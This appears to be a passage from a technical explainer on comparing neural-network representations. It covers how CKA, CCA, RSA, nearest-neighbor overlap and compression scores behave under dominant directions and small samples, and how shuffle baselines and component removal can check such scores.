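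Kornblith and colleagues also write linear CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of component i in one space and κⱼ the variance of component j in the other. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation, across inputs, between the values on these two components. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ κⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ κⱼ²)

Each pair of directions therefore counts in proportion to the product of their variances. Suppose both spaces have one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1. The inputs have the same values along the high-variance direction in both spaces, and the other directions are unrelated between the two spaces. CKA is 10,000/(10,000 + 99), or 0.99, even though the unrelated directions account for about half of the variance in each space.

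| What the two spaces share | CKA | CKA after whitening both |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large direction | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Only the 99 small directions | 0.01 | 0.99 |

For spaces of equal width, the whitened score is a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that ignores variance. Kornblith and colleagues prefer CKA for two reasons. First, networks trained from different random starting points have similar large components, which suggests the variances are meaningful. Second, any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all spaces with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. Whitening a small sample causes the same problem.

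"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting points. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, and CCA at most 10.6%. In Transformers, however, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The strongest evidence for weighting directions by variance therefore comes from image networks, and it doesn't show that the weighting is reliable in a language model with rogue dimensions.

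The formula also makes CKA largely insensitive to low-variance changes. If we delete all 99 small directions from one of the example spaces and compare the result with the original, CKA is still 0.995, even though a model that relied on those directions could fail completely without them.

Conversely, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that in many cases they could easily change the CKA value by altering a model's representations, without substantially changing what the model did. A CKA value, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether two models work alike.

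#### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions, people and species. It replaces the dot products with distances between inputs and correlates the distances in one space with those in the other. With Euclidean distance the mean cancels, but a dominant direction still controls the result. If the vectors are normally distributed and the distances are squared, the correlation in the example is again 0.99.

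With cosine distance, a shared mean can change the order of the distances, as shown earlier, so it is safer to center first.

### Four measures on 21 multilingual models

Holmström and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. They used CKA and three other measures to test how far 21 models from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families share representations between ten languages. Their text was 1,012 sentences, each available in all ten languages.

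**Per-neuron correlation** is the absolute correlation between a coordinate's values on the same sentences in two languages, averaged over all coordinates. It requires the coordinates to correspond, as they do within one model. Correlation removes each coordinate's mean and scale, so a single rogue dimension counts no more than any other coordinate. But a dominant direction that combines many coordinates can still raise the score. In the earlier example, the score is 0.01 if the shared direction lies along one coordinate and 0.50 if it involves all 100 equally, while CKA is 0.99 in both cases.

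**Clustering after projection.** This measure, which Holmström and colleagues call GMM dominance, works as follows.

1. Take 10,000 tokens from each language and keep the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two.
2. Fit a normal distribution to each language's tokens in the remaining space.
3. Count the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.

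**Nearest-neighbor overlap.** Interlingual local overlap (ILO) uses the same tokens but keeps every direction, and finds each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine. The *bridge score* B is the share of a language's tokens whose neighbors include tokens from at least three other languages. The *reachability score* R is the share of the other nine languages that appear among its tokens' neighbors. ILO is 2BR/(B + R), averaged over languages. With so many tokens, R should be close to 1, so an ILO of 0.63 means that B is about 0.46. If the ten languages were mixed at random, ILO would be about 0.965.

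A dominant direction affects a token's nearest neighbors less than it affects CKA. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have 1. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a token near the middle has about 8,000 others within one unit of it along the dominant direction. The remaining directions determine which of these are closest. CKA uses all pairs of tokens, and most pairs are far apart along the dominant direction.

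ILO uses cosine, so the shared mean can affect it. Holmström and colleagues therefore recomputed ILO after centering. The highest score across layers changed by at most 0.010 in any model. A version of ILO that used averaged sentence vectors changed by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in the most anisotropic models.

#### Which measures predict transfer

Holmström and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages. The tasks were reading comprehension, inference, commonsense reasoning, topic classification and question answering. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with average performance in the other languages. The p-values come from shuffling the performance scores only among models of the same family.

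| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Correlation without OPT | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| Per-neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Clustering after projection | 0.52 | 0.66 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

The choice of measure changes the conclusion about XGLM-4.5B, for example. Its ILO is 0.44, compared with 0.15 for OPT-6.7B, a mainly English model, and its transfer score is 0.55, compared with 0.41. But both models have a clustering score of 0.03, which suggests that XGLM-4.5B shares almost nothing between languages.

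ILO has the best support here, but 21 models from five families are a small sample, and within the XGLM family its correlation with transfer was −0.10. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that ILO and transfer may both depend on how closely languages mix in the space. They recommend ILO because it passed their controls, but they don't claim to have validated it as a measure of sharing.

#### Language information outside the top components

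In every model with a high clustering score, the projection kept only two components at the layer where the score was highest. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a vector's language at the high-scoring layers. Accuracy was about 10% using only the components that the projection kept, which is chance for ten languages, and 96% to 99% using only the discarded directions.

This explains the high scores. If the two remaining components carry no information about language, a token fits its own language best only one time in ten, so the expected score is 0.90, the same as with shuffled language labels. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 and SmolLM3-3B scored 0.89, so their scores are evidence only about those two components. If extreme first tokens created the two dominant components, leaving those tokens out could change the scores completely.

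The projection can also exaggerate changes during training. After instruction tuning, the clustering score of BLOOM-560M rose from 0.21 to 0.84, while its ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. The number of components at the best layer fell from 20 to 2. Holmström and colleagues describe sharing as appearing abruptly during pretraining. In a 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the clustering score rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. ILO rose in the same period, but they describe its rise across the BLOOM models as more gradual. Some of the abruptness may come from the projection, because a gradual change in the spectrum can suddenly reduce the number of components.

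The collapse to two components doesn't seem to harm the models, since Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B have transfer scores of 0.67 and 0.65, higher than those of any BLOOM, OPT or XGLM model.

#### Whether the cone inflates CKA

CKA varied only from 0.58 to 0.73 across the 21 models. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the narrow cone, which they say inflates CKA. But according to their appendix, they centered every column of each language's matrix before computing CKA, which removes the cone. The scores don't follow the mean cosine either. BLOOM-560M has the lowest mean cosine, 0.86, but its CKA of 0.66 is higher than the 0.58 of OPT-6.7B, whose mean cosine is 0.99.

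A dominant direction is a more plausible cause. The CKA comparison used averaged sentence vectors, in which an extreme first token can make one coordinate depend mainly on sentence length, as shown earlier. Long sentences tend to have long translations, so this coordinate would correlate between languages even if the model represented meaning in only one of those languages.

The number of sentences may also have raised the scores. Every sentence has a positive dot product with itself in both spaces, so the diagonals of the two matrices agree even when the spaces are unrelated. For n sentences and two unrelated, normally distributed spaces with the same participation ratio P, CKA is about P/(n + P).

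| Participation ratio | CKA of unrelated spaces, 1,012 inputs | CKA of unrelated spaces, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 or less |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The two effects together could produce the narrow range. Spaces with a dominant direction would score high because they share that direction, and evenly spread spaces would score high because the sample is small. To test this, a researcher could leave out the first token and use an estimator that sets the diagonals to zero, such as the one in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). More sentences would also help. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images, roughly ten times the number of inputs Holmström and colleagues had.

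CKA was more informative within a single model. In 18 of the 21 models, languages with a higher CKA to English tended to have better transfer, with a median correlation of 0.47. A likely reason is that the spectrum differs less between languages in one model than between models, so the distortion is similar for every language. CKA may therefore be useful for ranking languages within a model even though it failed to rank the models.

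### Compression metrics

Some researchers score a single space by how compact it is, on the theory that better models compress information more. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, examined a common version of this score:

compression = −½ Σ log λᵢ

CKA gives low-variance directions almost no weight, but this score can depend mostly on them. Suppose the variance in each of 900 directions falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. Each direction adds 2.3 to the score, for a total of about 2,070, although the total variance lost is less than 0.001. A 100-fold drop in the largest variance would also add only 2.3.

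Across 18 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.935 with model size but only 0.445 with performance on tests of factuality, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Zang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation with performance to directions that contain mostly noise. The correlation with size may arise because they add a small constant to every variance before taking logarithms, so each direction with almost no variance contributes about the same amount. Larger models usually have wider layers, with more such directions.

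Zang and colleagues propose three replacements, whose correlations with ability were 0.917, 0.926 and 0.965. The best one replaces each variance λᵢ with 0.1λᵢ + 0.9λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest, and then computes the original score. The new variances all lie between 0.9λ₁ and λ₁, so the score for a layer with D coordinates is (D/2) log(1/λ₁) plus at most 0.053 per coordinate. The score therefore depends almost entirely on D and λ₁. This removes the sensitivity to noise, but also nearly all other information about the spectrum. A useful control would test how well D and λ₁ alone predict ability.

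Most of the improvement also comes from comparisons between model families. Within the Qwen2.5, OPT and LLaMA3 families, the original score already correlated with ability at 0.829, 1.000 and 0.886, compared with 1.000, 1.000 and 0.943 for the best replacement.

### Destroying the correspondence and scoring again

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, proposes a general check for similarity scores: destroy the correspondence between the two spaces and see how much of the score remains. In the main test, Rahbar trained Pythia language models to match brain scans of people exposed to 627 sentences. An extra term in the training loss rewarded a high CKA between one layer of the model and the brain responses, which Rahbar had reduced to 128 components.

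In the smallest model, this training raised CKA from 0.095 to 0.337. This is a large increase, since the highest value to expect was about 0.54, the CKA between the responses of two halves of the participants. But models trained on brain responses shuffled between sentences reached 0.31, and so did models trained on random noise. Across three model sizes, the shuffled and random targets gave 83% to 92% of the score reached with the real targets, a difference of only 0.028 to 0.068. This difference was statistically reliable, but the training did not detectably improve the models' grammar.

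#### The score that shuffling leaves

Rahbar also compared the brain responses directly with a shuffled copy of themselves. The CKA was 0.051 when the responses had 32 components, 0.102 with 64, 0.204 with 128 and 0.409 with 256. These values are close to k/n, where k is the number of components and n is the number of sentences. Rahbar presents this as an observed pattern that might also depend on the spectrum.

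The principal-component formula explains the pattern. Shuffling the inputs of one centered space makes the average rᵢⱼ² equal to 1/(n − 1) for every pair of components. The average CKA after shuffling is therefore

√(P_X × P_Y) / (n − 1)

where P_X and P_Y are the participation ratios of the two samples. If the k components have equal variance, both ratios are k and the result is almost exactly k/n. The formula also predicts 0.186 for normally distributed noise with 128 coordinates, which matches Rahbar's measurement. For a space with a dominant direction, k/n would be much too high, so the participation ratio is the better basis for a baseline.

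This may also explain why training on broken targets worked so well. When 128 components have equal variance, most sentences are about equally far apart, so matching any version of the target could push the model to spread its variance over more directions. That would raise its participation ratio, which increases CKA even when the spaces are unrelated. A model with no relation to the brain responses would score 0.31 if its participation ratio were about 290. Measuring the ratio before and after training would test this explanation.

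#### What shuffling cannot detect

Shuffling reveals scores that don't depend on matching inputs, but it can't show how many directions the spaces share. In the earlier example with one shared direction, the participation ratio is 3.9. With 1,000 inputs, shuffling would lower CKA from 0.99 to about 0.004. The drop correctly shows that the spaces have something in common, but a researcher could easily conclude that they match almost completely. Removing the top component from both spaces would reduce CKA to about zero, apart from the small-sample effect, and show that they share only one direction.

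A thorough comparison therefore needs several scores.

1. Compute the measure on centered vectors, and report the number of inputs and both participation ratios.
2. Shuffle the inputs in one space many times and report the average score.
3. Shuffle only among inputs of similar length. If the score stays high, sentence length may account for much of it.
4. Remove the top one, two and three components from both spaces and recompute the original and shuffled scores each time.

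Significance tests can also mislead when they treat pairs that share a member as independent. In a separate experiment, Rahbar compared 272 ordered pairs drawn from only 17 languages. The effect of adding one language's grammar direction to another seemed to weaken as the distance between the languages grew (p = 0.0006). When Rahbar shuffled whole languages instead of treating the pairs as independent, the p-value rose to 0.155. The same problem affects any table of CKA scores between all pairs of layers, models or languages, because each one appears in many pairs.
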